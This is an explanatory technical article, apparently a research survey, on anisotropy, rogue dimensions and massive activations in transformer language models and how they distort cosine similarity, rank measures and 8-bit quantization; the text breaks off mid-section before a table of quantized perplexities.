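# Rogue dimensions and anisotropy in transformer representations, and how they confound similarity and geometry measures

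## What are anisotropy, rogue dimensions and massive activations?

A transformer language model represents each piece of text as a long vector of numbers. Researchers measure the angles and distances between these vectors to learn which words the model handles alike and how its layers differ. In many models, a few coordinates, called outlier dimensions, have values that are far larger or far more variable than those of the hundreds or thousands of others. Angles and distances are computed from sums over coordinates, so a few very large terms can determine the result by themselves. Anisotropy is the broader condition in which the vectors are spread unevenly across directions, and outlier dimensions are one cause of it.

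### The hidden state as a table

The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector with $d$ entries, or dimensions. In BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2, two early transformers that much of this literature examines, $d$ is 768. In larger models it runs to several thousand. Stacking the vectors of $T$ tokens gives a table with $T$ rows and $d$ columns, the hidden state. A row is a token, a column is a dimension, and a single cell is an activation. An invented example with five dimensions:

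| Token | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 | Dim. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (first token) | 0.3 | 31 | −0.2 | 1,900 | 0.1 |
| The | −0.4 | 29 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| cat | 0.2 | 30 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| slept | 0.1 | 32 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

Dimension 2 is large for every token, while dimension 4 is unremarkable except in one cell. People call both outliers, but the two affect measurements differently.

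The table keeps its shape as it passes through the model's layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the arrangement that most current models share as

$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i)),$$

where $H_i$ is the table that enters block $i$ and $F_i$ is what the block computes. The block reads a normalized copy of the table and adds its output to the original. The running sum is the residual stream. Since blocks only ever add to it, a huge value that one early block writes will stay there until a later block writes its opposite.

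Normalization keeps the blocks' inputs at a manageable scale. LayerNorm takes one row, subtracts the mean of its $d$ entries and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each dimension by a learned scale $\gamma_j$ and adds a learned bias $\beta_j$. RMSNorm, the simpler version in the formula above, leaves out the mean and the bias. It rescales the row $h$ to a fixed length, $\sqrt{d}\,h/\lVert h\rVert$, then applies a learned scale. With $d$ = 4,096 that length is 64, so no entry can exceed 64 before the learned scale is applied. The residual stream can therefore contain a value in the thousands while the blocks receive a much smaller one. In BERT, LayerNorm instead comes last in each layer, so $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ directly set how large column $j$ of the layer's output tends to be.

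### How the subject began

The usual way to compare two rows $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. It ignores length. Euclidean distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-v_i)^2}$, does not.

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how much a word's vector changes with the sentence around it in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo (an older recurrent network). The sentences came from a series of semantic-similarity contests, in which the same words recur in different contexts. The study used the average cosine between random words as a baseline, because a cosine of 0.95 between one word's vectors in two sentences is high if random words average 0 but low if they average 0.99. If vectors were spread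 evenly over all directions, the baseline would be 0. In GPT-2 it was instead roughly 0.6 in layers 2 through 8, then climbed steeply, and in the last layer any two words had almost perfect similarity.

Ethayarajh inferred that the vectors occupy a narrow cone, and suggested that this might be inherent to the way models adapt words to their context, or at least a by-product of it. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the effect in four transformers to between one and five dimensions, which they named rogue dimensions. In their account, the cone exists but lies along a few axes, and little can be learned from it about the rest of the space. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, recount how researchers first treated anisotropy as a pathology and later came to doubt that it was harmful, partly because some early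 conclusions rested on brittle measures.

### Two kinds of anisotropy

One source of the trouble is that the word covers two quantities. The older is mean-cosine anisotropy, the average over $n$ randomly chosen pairs of tokens:

$$A_{\cos} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)} \cos(x,y).$$

For pairs drawn independently, the expected cosine similarity equals the squared length of the mean of the normalized vectors, $\lVert \mathbb{E}[x/\lVert x\rVert]\rVert^2$. It therefore measures only how strongly the vectors point in a common direction.

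Spectral anisotropy comes from the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of the whole table. Each $\sigma_j^2$ is the amount of the table's total squared size that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions, chosen so that the first takes as much as possible. The measure is the first direction's share:

$$A_{\mathrm{spec}} = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

It runs from $1/r$, when $r$ directions share equally, up to 1. Papers differ in whether they first center the table by subtracting the average row from every row, and this choice matters. *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) centers the table, while *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses it as it stands.

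Two clouds of four points each in the plane show how much the measures can differ. Cloud A is small, round and far from the origin, with points at (11, 0), (9, 0), (10, 1) and (10, −1). Cloud B is centred on the origin and is ten times as long as it is wide, with points at (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

| | Mean cosine | Spectral, centered | Spectral, not centered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A (offset, round) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
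| Cloud B (no offset, stretched) | −0.33 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Cloud A is almost perfectly anisotropic by mean cosine, while cloud B is as spread out as four points can be. (With many points arranged like B's, the average would approach 0.) The centered spectral measure gives the opposite result, with cloud A scoring 0.50, the lowest possible in two dimensions. Centering cloud A removes the shared offset and lowers its mean cosine from 0.99 to −0.33 without moving the points relative to one another. The uncentered spectral measure is high for both clouds, so it doesn't distinguish an offset from a stretch.

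Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, used cases like this to argue that average cosine does not measure isotropy. In statistics, a distribution is isotropic when its variance is equal in every direction, which depends on the covariance matrix and not on the mean. They generated clouds of points centred on the origin with 1, 3 and 75 times as much variance along one axis as along the other, and all three scored as maximally isotropic by average cosine. In real models, the mean can be far from the origin. The entries of GPT-2's mean vector ranged from about −32 to 198. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, later found that penalizing average cosine during training shifted the mean of a model's vectors but did not change their isotropy.

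They also state that centering brings the average cosine to 0 whatever the shape of the data, which is slightly too strong. It holds for symmetrical clouds of points. But if one point lies at 10 on a line and ten points lie at −1, the mean is 0 and the average pairwise cosine is 0.64, because ten of the eleven points lie on the same side of 0. One extreme token among many ordinary ones produces this arrangement.

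Mean cosine is still useful because it shows how similar two unrelated words will look when compared by cosine. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports mean cosine and a covariance-based score separately, which seems sensible.

### Counting the directions in use

Spectral anisotropy looks only at the largest singular value. Two other measures use the whole spectrum to estimate how many directions the data occupy. Both start from shares $p_j$ that sum to 1. Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, introduced in 2007, is the exponential of the entropy of the shares. The participation ratio is the inverse of the sum of their squares:

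$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\Big), \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, proportional to the squared singular values of the centered table. Suppose those singular values are 3, 1 and 1. Their squares are 9, 1 and 1, so the shares are 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09. The effective rank is then 1.82 and the participation ratio 121/83, or 1.46. With three equal values both would be exactly 3. The participation ratio can never exceed an effective rank computed from the same shares, as *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) derives from Jensen's inequality, and the two coincide when some number of eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero.

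Squaring the singular values before computing effective rank can change the result greatly. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses covariance eigenvalues, which amounts to squaring, while *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) uses the singular values of the activations directly. Both cite Roy and Vetterli. For singular values of 3, 1 and 1, the effective rank is 1.82 with squaring and 2.59 without, a tolerable difference. The difference is much larger for 4,096 singular values of which one is 1,000 and the rest are 1, roughly what a single enormous activation might produce. In that case, the effective rank is 1.06 with squaring and about 1,313 without.

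Rudman and colleagues proposed IsoScore, a covariance-based measure, to replace average cosine. Its definition takes several steps but simplifies to $(\mathrm{PR}-1)/(d-1)$, which is the participation ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A paper that reports both IsoScore and the participation ratio is therefore reporting the same measurement twice.

### Large columns and extreme cells

The invented table above contained a column that was large for every token and a single extreme cell. Both patterns occur in real models.

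Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, described the column pattern in BERT and related models. In a brief experiment, they found that up to 95% of tokens in a Wikipedia corpus had abnormally large values at the dimensions they had identified (308 and 381 in BERT-base). Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found the same pattern while trying to store large models at low precision. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, the size at which outliers had spread to every layer, they counted about 150,000 outliers in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in six dimensions.

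Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the cell pattern "massive activations" in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In the hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, they found at most four massive activations among some 40,000 cells. They were in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. The largest was about 2,600, while the median magnitude was 0.2. In the 13-billion-parameter version, only the first token had them, whatever the word was. In other models, such as Mixtral-8x7B, they also occur at other punctuation marks and at words like "and" and "of". The values appear abruptly in an early layer, stay nearly constant through the middle of the network and shrink in the last few layers. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, still describe them as pervasive.

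The two patterns affect different measures. In the invented table, dimension 2 gives the three ordinary tokens pairwise cosines above 0.99, so the column makes random words look alike. The cell doesn't have this effect, since the first token's cosine with each of the other three is below 0.04. But the first token's row holds 99.9% of the table's total squared size, which is enough to make the uncentered spectral anisotropy at least 0.999.

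The literature's names follow these patterns only loosely, since each comes with its own criterion and its own place to look:

| Name | Coined by | Criterion | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue dimension | Timkey and van Schijndel | Dominates cosine similarity or Euclidean distance; mean far from zero, very high variance; no fixed threshold | Output of a layer |
| Outlier dimension | Kovaleva and colleagues | Learned scale and bias both at least 3 standard deviations from the mean, in at least half the layers | Weights of the LayerNorm that ends each layer |
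| Outlier feature | Dettmers and colleagues | Magnitude of at least 6, in at least 25% of layers and 6% of token positions | Inputs to the attention projections and to the first feed-forward matrix |
| Massive activation | Sun and colleagues (2024) | Magnitude above 100 and about 1,000 times the median or more | Residual stream, after a block has added its output |

The thresholds are conventions. Kovaleva and colleagues loosened theirs for two of their six BERT-family models, and Dettmers and colleagues set theirs so that their smallest model would have exactly one outlier feature. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, instead require a variance at least five times the average. A column with one very large cell could meet this requirement, though a column holding exactly 30 for every token would not. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations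 in Transformer Training* (2025) tracks the ratio of the largest value to the median.

In 2024, Sun and colleagues checked whether outlier features and massive activations share dimensions. Using a version of the Dettmers criterion, they found 10 and 25 outlier features in the two LLaMA2 models, none of which was a dimension with massive activations. This is partly due to the definitions, since a dimension that is extreme at one or two tokens in a long text cannot reach the required 6% of positions through those tokens alone. A dimension with massive activations could still have met the criterion by being moderately large at the other tokens, but none did in these models.

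Anisotropy also occurs without a dominant dimension of either kind. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) points out that a direction made up of many ordinary dimensions can account for most of the variance without any one of them standing out. In the last layer of multilingual BERT, random sentence pairs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.61, and the largest contribution from any outlier dimension was 0.03.

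## How can a few dimensions decide cosine similarity?

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so it is possible to work out how much each dimension adds. Timkey and van Schijndel define the contribution of dimension $i$ to the similarity of two vectors as

$$CC_i(u,v) = \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The contributions of all $d$ dimensions add up to the cosine. Averaged over many random pairs of tokens, they add up to the mean-cosine anisotropy $A_{\cos}$, so dividing a dimension's average contribution by $A_{\cos}$ gives its share of the anisotropy. If all 768 dimensions of a model contributed equally, each would have a share of about 0.13%.

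Each dimension contributes the product of the two tokens' values, so a dimension that is 10 for both tokens contributes 100 times as much as one that is 1 for both. For tokens drawn independently, a dimension's expected contribution is $(\mathbb{E}[x_i/\lVert x\rVert])^2$, the square of its average value after scaling every vector to length 1. If that average is zero, the dimension adds nothing to the expected cosine, however much its values vary.

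The last layer of XLNet, a language model from 2019, is an extreme case. Its dimension 667 has a mean of 180, while the other 767 dimensions have a mean of −0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.77. Suppose that dimension 667 is exactly 180 for every token and that the other entries vary independently. The expected cosine of two unrelated tokens is then about

$$\frac{180^2 + 767 \times 0.084^2}{180^2 + 767 \times (0.77^2 + 0.084^2)} \approx \frac{32{,}400 + 5}{32{,}400 + 460} \approx 0.986.$$

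Two unrelated tokens come out as nearly identical, and one of the 768 dimensions contributes all but 5 of the numerator's 32,405. Matching that dimension's squared size would take about 54,000 ordinary dimensions.

Timkey and van Schijndel measured 0.884 in that layer, not 0.986, so dimension 667 can't be constant. If it were near 0 for one token in fifteen and about 193 for the rest, its mean would still be 180, but its contribution would drop to 0.86, as they found.

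A dimension with smaller values can also matter. If one dimension is constant at $m$ times the typical size of the other 767, unrelated tokens have an expected cosine of about $m^2/(m^2+767)$. That gives 0.5 when $m$ is 28 and 0.9 when $m$ is 83.

### The shares in four models

In their first experiment, Timkey and van Schijndel ran BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained BERT), GPT-2 and XLNet on 85,000 tokens from random English Wikipedia articles and sampled 500,000 token pairs. Each model has 12 layers and 768 dimensions. For comparison, they included Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one 300-dimensional vector regardless of the sentence it appears in.

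In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, one dimension contributed at least 99% of the mean cosine. One dimension contributed 88% in layer 11 of BERT, and two contributed 66% and 26% in the last layer of RoBERTa. GPT-2 is less lopsided. Its top three dimensions each contributed about 27% in layer 11, and one of them reached 76% only in layer 12. Neither Word2Vec nor GloVe had a mean cosine above 0.13, and no dimension contributed more than 10.5% of it.

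The models also differ in which layer the effect begins. In BERT, one dimension accounts for at least two thirds of the mean cosine in every layer from the second upward. XLNet is close to isotropic through layer 3, with a mean cosine of about 0.05 or less. From layer 5, a single dimension dominates the mean cosine, which rises to 0.98 by layer 11.

### Why a constant offset can be harmless

A high mean cosine is not a problem in itself. Which of two words is closer to a third depends only on the order of the similarities, and adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change that order.

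Suppose that one dimension has the value $m$ for every token and that the rest of each vector has length $r$. If $c$ is the cosine computed from the rest alone, the full cosine is

$$\frac{m^2 + r^2 c}{m^2 + r^2},$$

which rises in a straight line with $c$. With the idealized XLNet numbers the line is almost flat, and values of $c$ from 0 to 1 end up between 0.986 and 1. The order survives in a very narrow band.

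If the lengths differ between tokens, cosine can rank pairs differently from $c$. Call the remaining parts of the two vectors $a$ and $b$. For large $m$, the cosine is close to $1 - \lVert a-b\rVert^2/(2m^2)$, so ranking pairs by cosine amounts to ranking them by Euclidean distance over the ordinary dimensions. The ordinary dimensions therefore still determine the ranking.

A dimension that varies between tokens does more damage than a constant one. Suppose, as an invented example, that two ordinary dimensions place "cat" at (1, 0), "dog" at (0.8, 0.6) and "tax" at (−0.6, 0.8). In the first case, a third dimension has the value 10 for every word. In the second, it has the value 10 for "cat" and "tax" but 2 for "dog".

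| Pair | Ordinary dimensions only | Third dimension constant | Third dimension varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.93 |
| dog, tax | 0.00 | 0.990 | 0.89 |
| cat, tax | −0.60 | 0.984 | 0.98 |

The constant dimension pushes every similarity toward 1 but keeps the pairs in the same order. The varying dimension makes "cat" and "tax" the most similar pair, although they had been the least similar.

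A dimension can dominate cosine similarity without raising the mean cosine if its large values are positive and negative equally often. The similarity of any particular pair then depends mostly on whether the two vectors have the same sign in that dimension.

### What happens when the dimensions are removed

Timkey and van Schijndel therefore ran a second experiment on the same pairs, computing each pair's cosine with all dimensions and again without the $k$ dimensions that contribute most. The squared correlation $r^2$ between the two sets of cosines is the share of variation in the full cosine that the remaining dimensions can account for. If $r^2$ is near 0, the full cosine reflects little besides the $k$ removed dimensions.

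| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share of top dimension | Share of top three | $r^2$ without top one | $r^2$ without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 2 | 0.612 | 32% | 67% | 0.990 | 0.899 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 28% | 81% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
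| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 98% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In BERT's layer 11 and XLNet's layer 12, removing just one of the 768 dimensions leaves almost no correlation between the cosine similarities before and after the removal. For Word2Vec and GloVe, the $r^2$ between the two sets of similarities is at least 0.93 even after removing the top five dimensions.

Removing only the top dimension has less effect in GPT-2's last layer, where $r^2$ is still 0.819, but removing the top three lowers it to 0.232. This is probably because the three dimensions take extreme values at the same tokens, so when one is removed, the other two still have a similar effect. Removing dimensions one at a time can therefore make a measure look more robust than it is.

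Layer 2 of GPT-2 has this kind of offset. Three dimensions account for two thirds of the mean cosine there, yet similarities computed without them still closely match the originals ($r^2$ = 0.899). The three dimensions raise all the similarities but have little effect on which pairs score as more alike.

The published values for $k=5$ are identical to those for $k=3$ in every layer of all four transformers, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the removal results are best treated as evidence about removing one and three dimensions only. A low $r^2$ also doesn't establish which of the two cosines is better. In the same study, correcting for the rogue dimensions generally improved the vectors' match with human ratings of word similarity. Zeroing these dimensions hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, so cosine in those models did not reflect what matters most to the output.

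Euclidean distance should be less vulnerable, because a constant offset cancels in the difference $u_i - v_i$. Consistent with this, in BERT's last layer $r^2$ was 0.990 for Euclidean distance without the dimension of highest variance, but 0.213 for cosine without its top contributor. In cosine similarity, the offset can also magnify small variations between tokens. If two tokens have the values $m+e$ and $m+f$ in a dimension, their product contains the term $m(e+f)$, and dividing by the vectors' lengths only partly cancels this term when the dimension is large but not overwhelming. The same dimension affects Euclidean distance only through $e-f$.

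Euclidean distance can still depend heavily on a few dimensions. In layer 9 of GPT-2, removing the three dimensions of highest variance left an $r^2$ of 0.002. Timkey and van Schijndel report a similar drop for XLNet, but their Euclidean figures for XLNet and RoBERTa match the cosine figures to the third decimal in every layer, which looks like a copying error.

Removing these dimensions also changes what earlier work appeared to show about context. Ethayarajh had found that, in extreme cases, a word's vectors in different sentences were no more similar than the vectors of random words. This suggested that upper layers encode a word's context and almost nothing of its identity. When Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the analysis without the top five dimensions, vectors of the same word remained clearly more similar than random pairs in every layer of every model.

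### Is anisotropy an artifact of a few dimensions?

Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is an artifact of cosine's sensitivity to a few outlier dimensions and not a global property of the space. The claim about outlier dimensions is well supported for most layers of their four models. They report that after they removed five dimensions, the mean cosine did not exceed 0.25 in any layer.

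That almost certainly doesn't include GPT-2's embedding layer, the vectors that enter its first block. Its mean cosine is 0.484, and no dimension contributes more than 5.4% of that. Even if the fourth and fifth largest contributions matched the third, removing the top five dimensions would leave a mean cosine of about 0.36. So one of the measured spaces is strongly anisotropic without any rogue dimension.

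The decomposition also has a limit, because mean-cosine anisotropy always reflects one shared direction, and the expected contributions only describe how that direction is spread over the coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in these models the shared direction lies almost exactly along one to three coordinate axes, so attributing anisotropy to a few dimensions is compatible with attributing it to a global direction. Rotating the whole space would spread that direction over hundreds of coordinates and remove the rogue dimensions, but leave every cosine unchanged.

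*Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, which treats outlier dimensions as only one source of anisotropy, applied the same decomposition to sentence vectors, each the average of a sentence's token vectors. A few dimensions can dominate the mean cosine in one model or layer but not in another. In the last layer of XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, random sentences had a mean cosine of 0.99, of which one dimension supplied 0.89 and another 0.09. The last layer of multilingual BERT had no dominant dimension, but at layer 8, with other texts, the mean cosine was 0.73, of which two dimensions supplied 0.55.

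*Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) also challenges the picture of a single narrow cone. It describes isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces, and finds that the vectors within them are isotropic. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) tested this by dividing the vectors into clusters and moving the mean of each cluster to the origin. The vectors from BERT and RoBERTa became almost isotropic, but those from GPT-2 did not, contrary to what Cai and colleagues had reported.

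Rajaee and Pilehvar suspect that the disagreement comes from using cosine to measure isotropy. This is plausible, since a centered but stretched cluster can pass the cosine test and fail a test based on variance. The cluster account may also overlap with the account based on rogue dimensions, which often take distinctive values at periods and at the first position. A dimension with two typical values splits the space into two groups, and centering each group would remove most of that dimension's effect.

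### Is it inherent to transformers?

One common explanation involves rare tokens in the vocabulary. Training raises the score of the token that comes next and lowers the scores of all others. Rare tokens are rarely the next token, so training keeps pushing their vectors in much the same direction.

In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) reasoned that models that read characters or bytes should be much less affected by this. They measured the mean cosine in four such families and found substantial anisotropy in at least one layer of every model. The models that both read and predict characters or bytes seemed even more anisotropic than the others. Speech models had a mean cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer.

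To look for a cause in the architecture, they fed random vectors into an untrained transformer block. The outputs were slightly more similar to one another than the inputs were. Adding a larger common offset to the inputs made attention sharper, meaning that each token gave more of its attention to fewer others. They then followed a BERT model through training. In each attention head, the average query and the average key (the two vectors whose product sets the attention between tokens) drifted into similar or opposite directions while attention sharpened. The researchers suggest that training favors sharp attention and that anisotropy comes with it.

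This is good evidence that rare tokens are not the whole cause. But the word "inherent" is stronger than the results support, because two of the study's vision transformers, MiT and ViT, had low mean cosines. Godey and colleagues didn't split the cosine by dimension, so their findings are compatible with a few dimensions accounting for the effect.

In a counterexample from language, Machina and Mercer (2024) found in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces. They traced this to how training adjusts the final LayerNorm. A LayerNorm can easily make embeddings more isotropic because its learned scale can shrink one dimension and its learned bias can cancel an offset.

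Before that point, Pythia's hidden states can be much more anisotropic. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the hidden states of the last token of different prompts in every layer except the last. The average cosine was around 0.8 in a Pythia model and around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, and it changed little from layer to layer. If the same holds for the large Pythia models, their blocks work on anisotropic vectors and the final normalization removes the anisotropy just before the prediction.

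Anisotropy also depends on the type of model. AIRI, a research institute, summarizes a study in which the spectral anisotropy of centered vectors was close to 1 in the middle layers of every decoder (a model that predicts the next token). Encoders such as BERT stayed locally isotropic almost throughout. Together, these results suggest that anisotropy is a common but not necessary outcome of training transformers.

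Bernas and colleagues (2026) add a mechanism to the word-frequency explanation. They assume that the vectors around a given token lie close to a curved surface, so small movements go much farther along the surface (in tangent directions) than away from it. For a typical movement of size $t$, the upper bound on the weight update is proportional to $t$ along the surface and to $t^2$ away from it. Training would therefore strengthen the tangent directions most, especially for frequent tokens, whose vectors stay in a small region.

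In ten models, researchers fitted a few dominant directions to activations from early in training. The gradients, which determine the weight updates, were often ten or more times as strong per direction along these as along an equal number of comparison directions. The contrast was usually weaker late in training. This supports the idea that training favors a few directions from the start. But the test measured gradients, not the cosine between hidden states, and it doesn't explain why a favored direction should coincide with a coordinate axis.

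### Is it harmful?

For ranking texts by cosine, the distinction between offset and variance matters more than the mean cosine. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models that turn a sentence into one vector, using seven datasets labeled for sentence similarity.

Parupudi calculated the share of total variance in each model's most variable dimension. The best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with the labels by an average of 0.055 in the nine models where this share was above 1%, and by 0.001 in the other ten. The successful alternatives either compare the rank order of the coordinates or add up absolute differences, so one huge value affects them less than it affects cosine.

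Across the 19 models, the variance share of the top dimension had a correlation of 0.95 with the improvement (0.91 without GPT-2, the most extreme case). For the mean cosine of random pairs the figure was only 0.69. Two models show why:

| Model | Mean cosine of random pairs | Variance share of top dimension | Do alternatives beat cosine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-large (trained for text similarity) | 0.70 | 0.2% | No, in its group |
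| Qwen2.5-7B (general language model) | 0.57 | 15% | Yes, by 0.067 |

E5-large has the higher mean cosine and the sounder ranking, as one would expect if its vectors share an offset that barely varies.

Parupudi also removed the ten directions of highest variance from each model. In the nine models with a dominant dimension, cosine's average correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%. In the other ten models, removing the top directions made cosine slightly worse, so those directions held useful information. The experiment is strong evidence that a few directions cause cosine's disadvantage, although removing them also removes whatever else they encode.

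### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the per-dimension decomposition on open models released in 2025 or 2026. Parupudi's measurements come closest, but the largest general language models they cover, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, are older. They also measure share of variance, which differs from contribution to cosine because it misses a dimension that is large but constant.

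Whether one to three dimensions dominate cosine similarity in current models remains an open question, and the mean cosine can't answer it. In Mistral-7B, Parupudi found a mean cosine of 0.47 for the last tokens of short sentences, while *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* reports about 0.2 for a Mistral model, also from last tokens. The figure evidently depends on the texts, the layer or the version of the model. Answering the question would take little more than rerunning the original experiment on current models.

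### Token tables are a separate matter

Some recent results on anisotropy concern a model's embedding and unembedding matrices rather than its hidden states. The embedding matrix holds a fixed input vector for each token, and the unembedding matrix converts the final hidden state into a score for every token. Studies of these matrices typically count every vocabulary token once, however rare, while hidden states come from running text, where common tokens dominate.

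Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, measured the embedding tables of six recent models. The mean cosine was between 0.01 and 0.13 in five of them, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.45 in the small SmolLM2-135M. By this measure most of the tables are close to isotropic, but the models' hidden states may not be. In XLNet, the mean cosine rose from 0.04 in the embedding layer to 0.98 in layer 11.

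Shravan also describes GPT-OSS-120B as about 60 times as anisotropic as the next model, excluding SmolLM2. This comparison uses the length of the table's average vector (21.99), which grows with the table's overall scale. But a mean cosine of 0.05 indicates that the vectors hardly share a direction.

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) asked whether the geometry of the unembedding matrix affects how well a model performs. Earlier studies had linked a low effective rank to the decline of small Pythia models late in training. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 models with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters, varying the batch size, weight decay and other settings.

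A higher effective rank tended to go with better predictions, but there were many exceptions in both directions. Larger batches consistently raised the rank but improved performance only up to a point. A 14-million-parameter model trained to match the smallest Pythia in everything but the arrangement of its attention blocks neither lost rank nor got worse. A version trained on less data in smaller batches lost much of its rank but didn't get worse, so low rank alone isn't enough to cause the decline, at least in models of this size.

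In the same models, the final hidden states had a low mean cosine and varied much less than the unembedding matrices. Models with similar hidden states could have very different unembedding matrices, and the paper advises against using one as a substitute for the other.

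## Are these the outliers that break quantization?

Large columns also cause problems for quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and speed up arithmetic. A few very large values can ruin the result. Dettmers and colleagues cite the work on rogue dimensions as earlier research on these outliers. The two literatures may not describe the same coordinates, though such citations suggest they do.

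### How one large value erases the others

Absmax quantization, a common method, converts a vector $x$ to whole numbers from −127 to 127, which fit in 8 bits:

$$x^{\mathrm{int8}} = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{127}{\max_j |x_j|}\,x\right).$$

Dividing by the same factor recovers approximate values. The largest entry therefore sets the gap between neighbouring values, and any entry smaller than half a gap becomes zero. In this invented example, only the fifth number differs:

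| Original vector | Gap | Stored integers | Recovered vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.20, −0.13, 0.08, −0.05, 0.16) | 0.0016 | (127, −83, 51, −32, 102) | (0.200, −0.131, 0.080, −0.050, 0.161) |
| (0.20, −0.13, 0.08, −0.05, 60) | 0.47 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 127) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 60) |

An outlier of 60 is realistic. In the largest model that Dettmers and colleagues analyzed, with 13 billion parameters, the most common outlier had a median of −58, while ordinary dimensions usually stayed between −3.5 and 3.5. If the largest value is 60, values in that ordinary range use only 15 of the 255 available integers. With 4 bits, the integers run from −7 to 7 and represent values 8.6 apart, so every value in that range rounds to zero.

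If each token has its own scaling factor, a massive activation reduces precision only in its own row. This doesn't help when a column has large values in nearly every row. A separate factor for each column would help, but multiplying by a weight matrix sums products across columns, and integers with different scales can't be added directly.

Dettmers and colleagues instead split the multiplication. Their method, LLM.int8(), keeps any column containing a value of 6 or more in 16 bits and converts the rest to 8 bits. In the 13-billion-parameter model, only about 0.1% of the columns needed 16 bits. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 12.45 at full precision, 19.08 with plain absmax and 12.45 again with the split. This is strong evidence that a few columns caused the increase in perplexity.

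### Was there a threshold at 6.7 billion parameters?

The same study made these columns famous by claiming they emerge at a particular scale. It applied the outlier-feature criterion, a magnitude of at least 6 in enough layers and token positions, to ten models. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of affected layers jumped from 62% to 100% and the share of affected positions from 28% to 75%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model is the one with 150,000 outliers in six dimensions.

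The change looked gradual when plotted against perplexity instead of size, and models with lower perplexity never had fewer outlier features than those with higher perplexity. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that a model's predictive quality, which depends on more than its size, determines when the outliers spread.

The evidence for a sharp threshold is weak. The models on either side of the jump came from different organizations, EleutherAI and Meta. Meta's next smaller model had 2.7 billion parameters, so within its series the change could have happened anywhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion. The perplexity curve isn't very smooth either, since the same two models differ by only 0.5.

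The damage from quantization doesn't follow the threshold closely. These are the perplexities of Meta's models with a separate scaling factor for each token and each column of the weight matrix:

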